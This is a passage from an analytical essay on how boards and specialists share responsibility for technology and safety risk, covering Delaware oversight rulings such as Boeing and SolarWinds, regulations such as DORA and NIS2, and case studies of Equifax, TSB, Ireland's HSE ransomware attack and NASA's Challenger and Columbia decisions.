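The shareholders also had a case that the directors had committed the second kind of breach, ignoring a warning. After the Lion Air crash, the chief executive did not write to the directors for about a week, and their first call on the subject was optional. In February 2019 the board decided to delay any investigation of its own. The court held that the crash, which killed 189 people, was a red flag about the plane's safety, and that the directors had treated it largely as a problem of publicity and legal exposure.

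The shareholders still had to show that the directors knew they were falling short. Part of their evidence was what David Calhoun, then the lead director, told journalists in 2019. He said the board met very soon after the first crash and considered grounding the planes. According to the complaint, neither was true. The court inferred that Calhoun knew what the board should have been doing. The claims against Boeing's officers failed because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue the officers.

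The directors settled two months later, without a trial. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a later opinion by the judge who decided the 2021 case, sets out the terms. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The company committed to an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, first set up in August 2019, and to a safety organisation reporting to both that committee and the chief engineer. It also promised to separate the posts of chair and chief executive and to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety.

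### The same board after the reforms

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX climbing out of Portland, Oregon, at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the panel to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the panel after they closed it. An FAA audit then alleged 97 failures to comply with the agency's rules, and shareholders sued again.

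In August 2026 Zurn dismissed the suit. By the time of the accident, Boeing's directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received reports on risks, recent incidents and employees' complaints. The shareholders used those reports to fill 95 pages with alleged warnings about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, debris left in aircraft and poor records. But the same documents showed managers responding to each problem, and some of the risks, such as debris, were unrelated to the missing bolts.

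The shareholders' best evidence was probably a 2023 report on "stamping", the practice of certifying that a manufacturing step is complete. Stamping mistakes had stayed at about the same level since 2021, and management admitted that its efforts had not yet meaningfully improved the situation. Zurn concluded that managers were still working on the problem. The board also knew that the FAA had sent letters of investigation, but the shareholders did not show that directors knew what the letters were about.

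The ruling is reasonable because if thorough reports counted as proof of guilt, directors would be better off receiving thin ones. But it also means that a board can meet its legal duty by receiving reports of a problem for two years while the problem stays the same. The 2021 settlement gave Boeing's directors far more information about safety, which helped them defend themselves in court over the 2024 accident but did not get the missing bolts put back.

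### Cyberattacks as a business risk

Directors of a hotel chain or a software company have so far had little reason to fear being sued successfully over a serious computer break-in, although the Boeing and Blue Bell rulings suggest that they should. Hackers entered the reservation system of the Starwood hotel group in 2014, two years before Marriott bought it, and Marriott did not discover them until 2018. It first estimated that they had reached the records of up to 500 million guests. In October 2021, a month after the Boeing decision, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Marriott's directors. The board had received regular security briefings and had been told that some of Starwood's payment card protections fell short, and management had said that it was fixing them. The fix came too late, but Zurn, citing the case, notes that a failed attempt to repair a problem is not generally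 a sign of bad faith.

SolarWinds's directors had done much less. In 2020 the company disclosed that hackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in an update to its network software. As many as 18,000 customers, including federal agencies, installed the update. SolarWinds had given two board committees responsibility for cybersecurity, but one had received only a single briefing on it, and neither had reported on it to the full board in about two years before the attack. The Court of Chancery considered this poor oversight but dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2022, because a reporting system existed, however weak, and the shareholders had not identified any law that the directors knowingly let the company break.

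Security was at least as central to SolarWinds as food safety was to Blue Bell. But Blue Bell had to follow detailed food-safety law, while SolarWinds was the victim of a crime and had broken no comparable rule on preventing one. Delaware judges treat spending on protection against criminals as a matter of business risk, which directors may weigh as they see fit. They are much stricter about legal compliance, because no board has discretion to break the law. The SolarWinds judge could imagine extreme facts that might make directors liable for a business risk alone, but knew of no Delaware decision that had imposed such liability.

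Courts draw this line because they are bad at judging, after a disaster, whether the odds had looked acceptable beforehand. Directors of the hotel-booking company who let the CIO postpone the repair for three months would have taken a gamble near the break-even point, and a judge who knew that the attack had happened would find it hard to assess that gamble fairly. The drawback is that directors' liability for ignoring a danger depends largely on whether a legislature or regulator has already written a rule about it, and little on how much harm the technology can cause.

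Technology cases can go much further where such a rule exists. Shareholders of Meta alleged that its directors had let Facebook violate a 2012 federal order on users' privacy, for which the company had paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled for $190 million on the second day. In 2024, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that T-Mobile's directors had exposed customers to hackers by letting their controlling shareholder pool data to train AI. The 2026 Boeing opinion, which reviews the law at length, still relies on the Marriott and SolarWinds decisions.

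### Officers and their specialists

It was unclear whether executives had a duty of oversight until January 2023, when the Court of Chancery ruled that they do in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of committing harassment and ignoring signs of it. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the areas they run, and must report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. Shareholders must prove bad faith, as they must in oversight cases against directors.

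The ruling fits the way companies divide technology risk. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while a CISO's covers mainly information security. A CISO who qualifies as an officer and deliberately hides an unlawful security hole from their superiors could therefore be liable, even if the directors never learned of it. The engineer who found the hole has no such duty because they are not an officer.

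In practice officers have the same protection as directors from shareholders' suits, because the board normally decides whether to sue them. Morris James reports that in March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received. The claim against the former executive then failed too, because the board was able to decide whether to sue.

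Regulators can sue a specialist without suing the board. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, sued SolarWinds and its head of security over how they had described the company's cybersecurity to investors. It did not sue the directors. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

### Relying on experts

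Directors who cannot read computer code have to rely on people who can, and Delaware law protects them if they do so in good faith. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law covers reliance on the company's records and on information from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. The director must also reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's professional competence, and the adviser must have been chosen with reasonable care.

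The booking company's directors could therefore rely on the security team's estimate of a 2% to 10% chance of attack, even if it later proved too low. They could not safely rely on the same estimate from the head of sales. They also lose the protection if they have reason to know the estimate is wrong, for example because the CISO told them that someone removed the worst cases from it.

The Delaware Supreme Court set another limit in 1985. Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale in a two-hour meeting, based mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not studied what the company was worth. The court held that the talk was not the kind of report that directors could rely on, because the chief executive was uninformed and they had asked almost no questions. In a 2000 case about executive pay at Disney, the court added that directors lose the protection if they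 did not actually rely on the expert, or if they missed an issue so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert had told them.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on information they have received, so it does not help directors who never arranged to receive any. Blue Bell's board could not claim to have relied on its food-safety staff, because those staff had no regular way of reporting to the board. The section does not cover officers either, so a chief executive who acts on the CISO's advice has to argue from the general law that doing so was reasonable.

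### Rules that name the board

Delaware's duty applies to every kind of risk and leaves the details to directors. Several newer rules specify what a board must do about technology. The most demanding is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 makes the "management body" ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. That body must decide how much technology risk the firm will tolerate, instead of concurring with a limit as under COSO's framework. It must also approve the firm's resilience strategy, set the budget, approve the audit plans and the policy on using outside suppliers, and review the arrangements for keeping the business running in a crisis.

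NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport and health, is shorter and covers far more companies. Article 20 requires management bodies to approve their organisation's security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for violations. For the most important organisations, authorities can also seek a temporary ban on a chief executive who fails to correct serious problems. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

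Neither law separates directors from executives as clearly as Delaware law does. In a company with a single board, the management body includes the executives who sit on it. In countries where companies have one board to manage and another to supervise, national law affects which board must act. A rule that "the management body" must approve the security plan may therefore require less of outside directors than it first appears to.

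New York's financial regulator is clearer on this point. Its cybersecurity regulation, which it strengthened in November 2023, requires a firm's senior governing body, usually the board or one of its committees, to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, review management's reports regularly and confirm that the security programme has enough resources. The CISO must report to that body in writing at least once a year and must promptly report serious problems. A CISO who thinks that the chief financial officer has underfunded a repair can therefore say so in a report that the directors must read. Every year the CISO and the highest-ranking executive must sign a statement that the firm has complied, or an acknowledgement that it has not.

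The SEC's 2023 rule requires listed companies to describe each year how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, how it is informed about that risk, and what role and expertise management has. The SEC dropped a proposal to make them disclose directors' expertise as well. Companies must also report a serious incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The rule requires only disclosure, so a company could comply by stating truthfully that its board does very little, although few would want to publish that. In May 2025, banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the four-day requirement, and in January 2026 the SEC's chair opened a review of Regulation S-K, the set of disclosure rules that contains the annual requirement.

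British regulators can fine companies for technology failures, as they did the bank TSB, but Britain also relies on disclosure through the UK Corporate Governance Code. Under Provision 29, which applies to financial years beginning in 2026 or later, the board should review the company's risk controls at least once a year and declare in the annual report whether the most important ones were working at the end of the year. If any were not, the board should describe them and explain what it is doing about them. According to the accompanying guidance, the most important controls may include those over cybersecurity and AI. Companies may depart from the code if they explain why. A board that makes the declaration needs evidence for it, much of which has to come from specialists and internal auditors.

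King V, the governance code that South Africa's Institute of Directors published in October 2025, is also voluntary for most organisations. It makes the governing body responsible for the direction and oversight of data, information and technology, including AI, while management carries out the policies. The governing body remains accountable for what it delegates.

| Rule | What the board must do itself | What it can leave to others | How it binds |
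|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware oversight duty | Make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, and respond to red flags | The design and running of the system | Shareholders' suits, which need proof of bad faith |
| DORA, Article 5 | Set risk tolerance; approve strategy, budget, audit plans and supplier policy | Daily management of technology and security | EU law for financial firms; national penalties |
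| NIS2, Article 20 | Approve security measures, oversee them and take training | Designing and running the measures | National laws, with possible personal liability |
| New York cybersecurity regulation | Understand the subject, review reports and confirm resources | The programme itself, under a CISO | State penalties for financial firms |
| SEC disclosure rule (2023) | No set task; the company describes the board's role | Everything, if it discloses this | Securities law |
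| UK Code, Provision 29 | Review important controls and declare whether they work | Testing and collecting evidence | Comply or explain |
| King V | Set direction, approve policy and oversee | Carrying out the policy | Voluntary for most; organisations explain how they apply it |

All of these rules let specialists do the technical work. DORA reserves the most decisions for the top of the company, and the SEC's rule reserves none. Even under DORA, directors can approve whatever a CIO has drafted.

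That may be why the European laws also regulate what directors know. DORA requires members of the management body to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date, with regular training in proportion to their firm's risks, and NIS2 requires training too. New York lets a board rely on advisers for part of its understanding. Delaware sets no minimum level of knowledge, so a director who understands nothing about computers can comply with its law by choosing competent experts, reading their reports and acting on their warnings.

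These rules can also change what Delaware's duty covers. A Delaware company that runs a bank in New York must obey New York's cybersecurity regulation, so a missing safeguard may be a violation of law as well as a business risk. If its directors learn of the violation and knowingly do nothing, they are in a much weaker legal position than SolarWinds's directors were.

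## What went wrong when boards left technology risk to specialists?

The law lets directors rely on specialists, and most boards could not do their work otherwise. Three organisations relied on specialists before suffering a large technology failure: Equifax, an American credit bureau; TSB, a British bank; and the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. Each had a formal process for managing the risk that later hurt it. In each, somebody below the board had information that could have prevented or limited the failure.

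### Equifax and the missed patch

Equifax collects records of people's debts and payments and sells credit reports to lenders. In 2017 hackers stole personal details of 148 million people, or 56% of American adults, according to *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff. During their 14-month investigation, the staff read more than 122,000 pages of documents but formally interviewed only three former employees, according to the committee's announcement, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). The announcement calls the breach "entirely preventable". The Democratic staffs of the House Oversight and Science Committees complained in *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018) that the report left out their proposed reforms, but they did not dispute its account of the breach.

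On paper, two executives shared responsibility for the risk. The CIO ran the computer systems, and the chief security officer (CSO) set security rules and watched for threats. Heads of security often report to the CIO, but this CSO reported to the company's chief legal officer, so only the chief executive had authority over both. The arrangement began around 2005, when the CIO and CSO of the time could not work together, and it stayed in place after both had left. *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the committee objected to an "accountability gap" between the CSO's staff, who designed the protections, and the CIO's staff, who ran the systems that needed them.

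Equifax's security specialists learned of the flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build websites, almost as soon as it became public. The Department of Homeland Security warned the company on 8 March 2017. The next day the security team emailed more than 400 employees and told anyone responsible for a system running Struts to install the patch within 48 hours. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that a developer who knew where Equifax used Struts was not on the mailing list. The developer's manager was on the list but did not forward the email. The security team then scanned the company's systems for the flaw but did not search the right folder and found nothing.

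The unpatched system was a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit records. The security team had sent a warning, and its scan had found no problem. The staff who ran the website had received no instruction. Both teams could therefore believe they had done their work. Nobody was responsible for checking that every system was safe, and Equifax had no complete list of its systems.

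Hackers entered through the website on 13 May, two months after the warning, and stayed for 76 days. They found a file of unencrypted passwords and used it to open 48 other databases. Equifax had a device that should have inspected the traffic leaving the site, but its security certificate had expired 19 months earlier, so the stolen data passed through uninspected. Staff renewed the certificate on 29 July and noticed the suspicious traffic almost immediately.

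Senior executives at Equifax knew little about how the company patched its software. The CIO told the Senate subcommittee that responsibility for patching sat six levels down. An internal audit in 2015 had found more than 8,500 weaknesses that the company had left unpatched for over 90 days, and it described patching as an honour system. Equifax never carried out a follow-up audit to check whether managers had fixed the problems.

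On 31 July the CIO told the chief executive about suspicious activity on the dispute website. The chief executive later testified that nobody mentioned stolen personal information until 15 August. The lead director heard on 22 August and the rest of the board two or three days later. Equifax told the public on 7 September. This delay left consumers with less time to protect themselves, but it did not help the hackers, because staff had taken the website offline on 30 July. The months before then mattered more, because executives had never heard about the missing patch and so directors could not have asked about it. Directors could still have asked what had happened since the 2015 audit.

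By May 2019 Equifax put the cost of the breach at about $1.4 billion, including money set aside for a settlement with regulators and consumers. The settlement, announced that July, was for up to $700 million. The CIO and the CSO retired eight days after Equifax announced the breach publicly, and the chief executive left eleven days later.

Equifax's former chief executive told Congress that the breach happened because one person did not pass on the warning and one scanner did not find the flaw. The day before, Equifax had dismissed a senior vice-president in the IT department for not forwarding the warning email. The dismissed executive told the committee in an interview that nobody could sensibly expect a senior vice-president to forward every security alert to people three or four levels below. This is a good defence, because protection that depends on each of 400 people forwarding an email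 will eventually fail, and the person who fails to forward it did not design the system. Equifax objected that it had only a few hours to review the committee's report, and said it had found significant inaccuracies in that time.

### TSB and the replanned migration

After the British bank TSB separated from Lloyds, a larger bank, it kept renting Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and had its technology subsidiary, Sabis, build a replacement. TSB moved its customers to the new platform over a weekend in April 2018. Up to 1.9 million of them then could not bank online, some for several weeks (BBC News, *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). TSB's board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate and published its report in November 2019.

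In this case, TSB's CIO was responsible for the risk. British regulators approve a named senior manager for each important function at a bank and can penalise that person for neglecting it. The CIO held the post that covered technology and its suppliers, and kept that duty when TSB hired Sabis. The board had to approve the migration plan and the final decision to go ahead.

TSB first planned to migrate in November 2017. That September it announced a delay to the first quarter of 2018, before it had finished working out how long the remaining work would take. *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank*, a summary of the regulators' findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes this as planning from right to left. In both the original plan and its replacement, the bank chose an end date and fitted the work to it, when it should have estimated each stage and added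 up the time.

The directors did question the new timetable. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes Slaughter and May's conclusion that they asked "a number of pertinent questions" but left out "certain additional common sense challenges". Some parts of the work were as much as seven months behind, and the new plan allowed about four more months. The most telling challenge the directors missed was to ask how the bank would make up the difference, which required no understanding of banking software. The bank did so by running tests in parallel and cutting some of them back. Mishcon de Reya reports that the bank reduced its tests of how the platform would cope with large numbers of customers, and took some of those decisions outside the committee that should have made them.

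The board could also have asked why so many customers had to move in one weekend. ITPro's *TSB's IT disaster pinned on 'big bang' approach to migration* treats that choice as the main cause. IT Europa reports TSB's response that it planned and tested for over four years and moved its cash machines, card payments, mortgages and mobile app in earlier stages. Both accounts can be true, because the early stages moved systems and the last weekend moved most of the customers. IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, told Computer Weekly about a more cautious approach it had taken at a comparable bank. It ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what went wrong, then opened the new platform to project members, staff and selected groups of customers before anyone else.

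The new platform ran in two data centres, but Sabis tested only one of them under realistic conditions. It wanted to avoid interrupting customers' use of cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. TSB's board did not know about this choice, so it could not weigh the risk against a few nights without cash machines. The bank has since accepted that testing both centres might have revealed the faults before they affected customers.

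TSB's former chief executive, Paul Pester, blamed the supplier, Sabis. He said that if the findings were right, Sabis had "rolled the dice" and the decision had been kept from the chief executive and the board (Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019). The supplier was probably not the only obstacle to informing the bank's leaders. Williams reports that the bank's own technology chief failed to alert management to problems after making an "ill-judged" assessment of them (*TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, 2019). Mishcon de Reya adds that responsibilities for testing changed without the knowledge of the board or its committees.

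Shortly before the migration, Sabis confirmed in writing that it was ready. TSB treated this promise as assurance, although Sabis depended on dozens of subcontractors and what it wrote about them was largely what they expected to do. Slaughter and May later concluded that Sabis "was not ready to operate the new platform". The mistake was easier to make because Sabadell owned both companies. TSB could not threaten to take its business elsewhere, and a director who doubted Sabis was also doubting the bank's owner.

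The failure cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, according to *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). Sabadell had told investors to expect savings of about £160 million a year from leaving Lloyds's systems, so three more months of preparation would have cost roughly £40 million. The delay would have been worth that cost if it lowered the chance of this failure by more than about 12 percentage points (40 ÷ 330). The directors could not have known the £330 million figure in advance, but they could have asked for an estimate of it and for the executives' view of the odds, as the hotel-booking company's board might have done.

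In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's two main financial regulators, fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. Four months later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former CIO, Carlos Abarca, for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised Sabis properly. It found that he had not obtained enough evidence that the supplier was ready. He paid £81,620, after a 30% reduction for settling. The regulators did not fine any of the outside directors, who had relied on the CIO much as he had relied on Sabis. Personal accountability at TSB therefore fell on the executive closest to the technology, which follows from a system that makes named individuals responsible for particular areas.

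TSB's chairman apologised to customers but said the report "doesn't paint the full picture", and the board disagreed with some of its findings. The bank still conceded that it could have planned and prepared differently, and it changed its leadership and took direct control of its IT operations (TSB, 2019).

### The attack on Ireland's health service

The HSE employs or funds more than 130,000 staff at about 4,000 locations. At 1 a.m. on 14 May 2021, criminals triggered ransomware across its network, encrypting files so that staff could not use them. The HSE switched off all its computers to contain the attack. Doctors lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and email, and went back to pen and paper. According to The Stack, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

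The HSE's board commissioned a review from the accounting and consulting firm PwC and published it in December. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), named after the ransomware, relies on documents and selected interviews, and PwC did not independently verify everything it was told. PwC also sells the kind of help it recommends. But the findings about who held which post are easy to check, and the HSE published them even though they are embarrassing to it.

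PwC found that the HSE had no "single responsible owner for cybersecurity" among its senior executives or managers, which PwC considered highly unusual for an organisation of that size. The HSE had no CISO and no executive committee dedicated to cybersecurity. Its CIO had been interim since late 2018 and had little practical authority over the other organisations on the national health network. The HSE had more than 70,000 computers and other devices, but only about 15 people in security roles, two of them students. PwC judged that they lacked the expertise for the work expected of them.

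A stronger CIO would still have had trouble giving orders. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) notes that Ireland's public hospitals include voluntary hospitals, which are separate legal bodies. They made their own security decisions but shared a network, so a weakness at one endangered the others. No agreement set minimum standards for connecting to the network. Its designers had left it largely undivided so that staff could easily reach the programs they needed, which made access just as easy for an intruder.

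Specialists saw signs of the attack before it did any visible damage. It began on 18 March, when someone opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The computer's antivirus software had not been updated for more than a year. On 10 May one hospital found malicious activity on a central server. On 12 May another, which PwC calls Hospital A, passed alerts to the office of the HSE's CIO. The next day the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about threats that the software had not dealt with. None of these warnings led the HSE to open an investigation. Hospital A and the Department of Health blocked attacks on their own networks on 13 May, a few hours before the attacker activated the ransomware elsewhere.

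The board had known about the danger in general terms for two years. Cybersecurity had been on the HSE's corporate risk register as a "High" risk since early 2019. At the time of the attack, the HSE scored the risk at 16 out of 25, which it calculated by multiplying a likelihood of four out of five (a probability of about 75%) by an impact of four out of five ("Major").

That was a good forecast, but a score of 16 does not distinguish a bad month at one hospital from the loss of every hospital's computers on the same morning. It also does not show which weakness makes an attack likely or how much a repair would cost. PwC concluded that managers had presented IT risks to the board several times but never fully explained how exposed the organisation was. Nobody had compared the score with a defined risk appetite, so directors had no agreed point at which it became too high. Unlike the amber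 square that hid a difficult decision from the hotel-booking company's directors, the warning to the HSE's directors was plain, but it came without any decision for them to make.

Each quarter a committee of the HSE's board reviewed the reports on the risk register. In September 2020 the committee responsible for performance discussed cybersecurity with management, who then revised their plan for reducing the risk. Two members of that committee had led IT in large organisations, though neither was a security specialist. Many of the plan's actions were due after May 2021, when the attack happened, and PwC found that the actions managers had completed before it made no material difference to the risk. Following the plan's progress did not show the committee whether the HSE was becoming safer.

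It took the HSE until 21 September to restore all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, against an international average of 207, and then 130 days to recover, against an average of 70. The detection time is less impressive than it looks, because the attackers revealed the attack themselves by setting off the ransomware. The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, and it copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally. It was lucky that the criminals published a working key for the encrypted files on 20 May, although the government had refused to pay them. PwC thinks some data would probably have been lost without the key.

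Byrd (2021) circulated a press report that put the cost to the health service at €100 million, including 30,000 replacement devices and the work of catching up on thousands of cancelled appointments. That figure does not include the harm to patients whose treatment was delayed. The HSE's operating budget for IT in 2021 was €82 million, out of total spending of nearly €22 billion. At the register's probability of 75%, a €100 million loss is an expected loss of €75 million, almost as much as the whole IT budget. This is only a rough guide, because the register did not give a period for its 75% and the cost estimate came after the attack. Still, nobody had combined the register's probability with a sum of money, which a board could have used to argue for a larger budget.

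The HSE's best defence is that it could not raise money from customers or investors, and had to ask the government for funds to replace old systems. Staff told PwC that money tended to go to new projects and features, while the systems beneath them went without maintenance. The attack also came in the second year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when a health service had good reasons to focus on other things. PwC praised the staff's response, and credited earlier crises with improving the HSE's handling of this one. The funding limits and the pandemic explain why repairs were slow, but not why no one held the job of CISO, since that salary would have been a tiny part of the HSE's budget.

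### Where the fault lay

Delegation was not the mistake in any of the three cases. Equifax's directors could not have searched for copies of Apache Struts themselves, and TSB's board would have chosen software tests badly. The events of 13 May 2021 in Ireland provide some evidence for delegation, because staff at Hospital A and the Department of Health stopped the same attackers that week without help from any board. They noticed a threat to systems they controlled and could act on it at once. The comparison is imperfect, since the attackers may have tried less hard against those two organisations.

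| | Equifax | TSB | HSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the risk | Two executives, with a gap between them | The CIO, for a platform the supplier built and ran | Nobody |
| What directors did not learn | That staff had not fixed the patching problems from 2015 | That Sabis had fully tested only one data centre | How easily an attack could spread between hospitals |
| What stood in for proof | A clean scan | A letter from the supplier | Progress through a plan |
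| A question that needed no expertise | How do we know that every system has the patch? | Why are four months enough if we are seven behind? | What could hospitals still do with every computer off? |

The lack of a named owner for technology risk explains most of what happened at the HSE and part of what happened at Equifax. It cannot explain what happened at TSB, which had a CIO with the authority and the personal liability. Naming an owner gives everyone else somebody to ask, and perhaps somebody to punish, but it does not guarantee that the owner will find out what is wrong.

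The investigators also disagreed about where a head of security belongs. The House report criticised Equifax for keeping the CSO outside the CIO's department. PwC recommended that the HSE's new CISO report to a new chief technology officer, with access to the top executives. After its breach, Equifax had its new CISO report directly to the chief executive. A security chief who works for the CIO can get patches installed but may lose arguments about closing a profitable system. Reporting to someone else leaves the security chief free to object but unable to install anything. The choice probably matters less than whether some executive below the chief executive has the time and authority to settle disputes between security and IT. No such dispute arose at Equifax, because neither department knew that anything was left undone.

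All three boards received incomplete information, but for different reasons. At TSB, some people knew about the limited testing and did not pass it on. At Equifax, no one could have reported that the website was still vulnerable, because no one knew. The HSE's score reached the board unaltered, but without the explanation the board needed to make use of it. Escalation rules would have helped most at TSB, where a sensible rule would have sent any cut in testing to the board's risk committee. They would not have helped Equifax, because employees can escalate only the problems they have noticed.

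Better questions have a similar limit. If TSB's directors had asked whether Sabis had tested both data centres, Pester might have said yes in good faith and been wrong. The arithmetic question was better because the numbers were already in the board's papers and anyone in the room would have recognised a weak answer. Questions work best when directors ask to see something, such as the list of systems and the date of each patch, the test results for each data centre, or a hospital running for a day with its computers off.

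The clearest weakness shared by Equifax, TSB and the HSE was that nobody independent checked whether the work had been done. Equifax's auditors found the problem in 2015 but did not return to it. TSB relied on a supplier's word, and the HSE relied on a list of completed actions. A board can arrange independent checks without understanding the technology, by asking internal auditors or an outside firm to test a few important claims and report directly to the board. Such checks are cheaper than a new committee, but they also have limits. Boeing's directors received regular, detailed safety reports before the 2024 accident, and no inspection caught the four missing bolts.

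### Judging with hindsight

Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers overruled engineers who had objected to the launch. These failures involved no such argument, so investigators had to decide which emails and scores should have alarmed people, already knowing how events had turned out. The Struts warning stands out in a report about Struts, but the employees who received it in March 2017 were receiving many other security alerts too.

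Another limitation is that the investigations studied only organisations that had failed, so they cannot show how many others had expired certificates, hurried timetables or no CISO and came to no harm. PwC mentions that the FBI had counted at least 16 attacks on American health-care organisations with the same ransomware by May 2021, which suggests that the HSE's weaknesses were common. If so, its board was unlucky as well as careless, and other boards that were just as careless have never been investigated.

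One fair way to judge each organisation is by what it had written down beforehand. Equifax told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours, and its own auditors had reported that it was bad at patching. The HSE had rated a major attack as likely and then went two years without a head of security. Neither criticism depends on hindsight. TSB's directors have a stronger case, because they had already postponed the migration once, they asked sensible questions, and people below them withheld or never obtained the fact they most needed. Their approval of the timetable is harder to defend, because they had both the seven-month and the four-month figures at the time.

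## What went wrong when specialists were overruled or ignored?

At Equifax and TSB, the people in charge did not know about the danger. NASA, the US space agency, lost two space shuttles after engineers warned of the danger and managers went ahead without finding out whether the warnings were right.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, questioned the engineers and managers who took part in the launch decision.

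On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, learned that the temperature would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about -6°C) overnight. In a conference call that evening, they advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Soot had blown past some of the rings on that flight. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to trying to seal a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

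NASA's managers replied that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and asked Boisjoly for figures, which he did not have. The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. All four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or colder had O-ring damage, as had only three of the 20 warmer ones, but nobody on the call compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice, though he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager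 in the room then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without polling the engineers, that Thiokol would recommend launching.

The managers' technical argument was that O-rings had sealed in tests even with pieces cut out of them, but those tests had taken place at ordinary temperatures. Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. The main fault was in what the managers asked the engineers to prove. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night its staff tried instead to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not, so any gap in the data counted in favor of launching.

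### What senior officials never heard

The officials above Mulloy who made the final decision did not know about the argument. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to report it to them, although his deputy had suggested doing so. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but they did not mention the O-rings.

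Mulloy argued that the launch rules set no temperature limit for the joints, so nobody had broken a rule or needed a waiver (permission to depart from one). He believed the problem belonged at his level and had been resolved there. NASA had an escalation rule, but it did not cover the risk that worried the engineers. NASA had also placed a formal restriction on launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, but Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich's knowledge.

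The launch director testified that NASA would not have launched if he had known of the engineers' limit. This is plausible, because NASA had called off the previous day's launch over crosswinds, though anyone would want to believe it after seven deaths. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that the commission's chairman complained of witnesses who had in effect voted "maybe", and said people should have to take a position and leave a record of it.

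### The photographs of Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned, hot air entered through the damage and destroyed the wing, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests for military images of the shuttle in orbit. The Defense Department began planning to take them, but NASA told it to stop within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, but she never asked the engineers who were assessing the damage.

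Those engineers then heard that they had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before they could get them. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired their team, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

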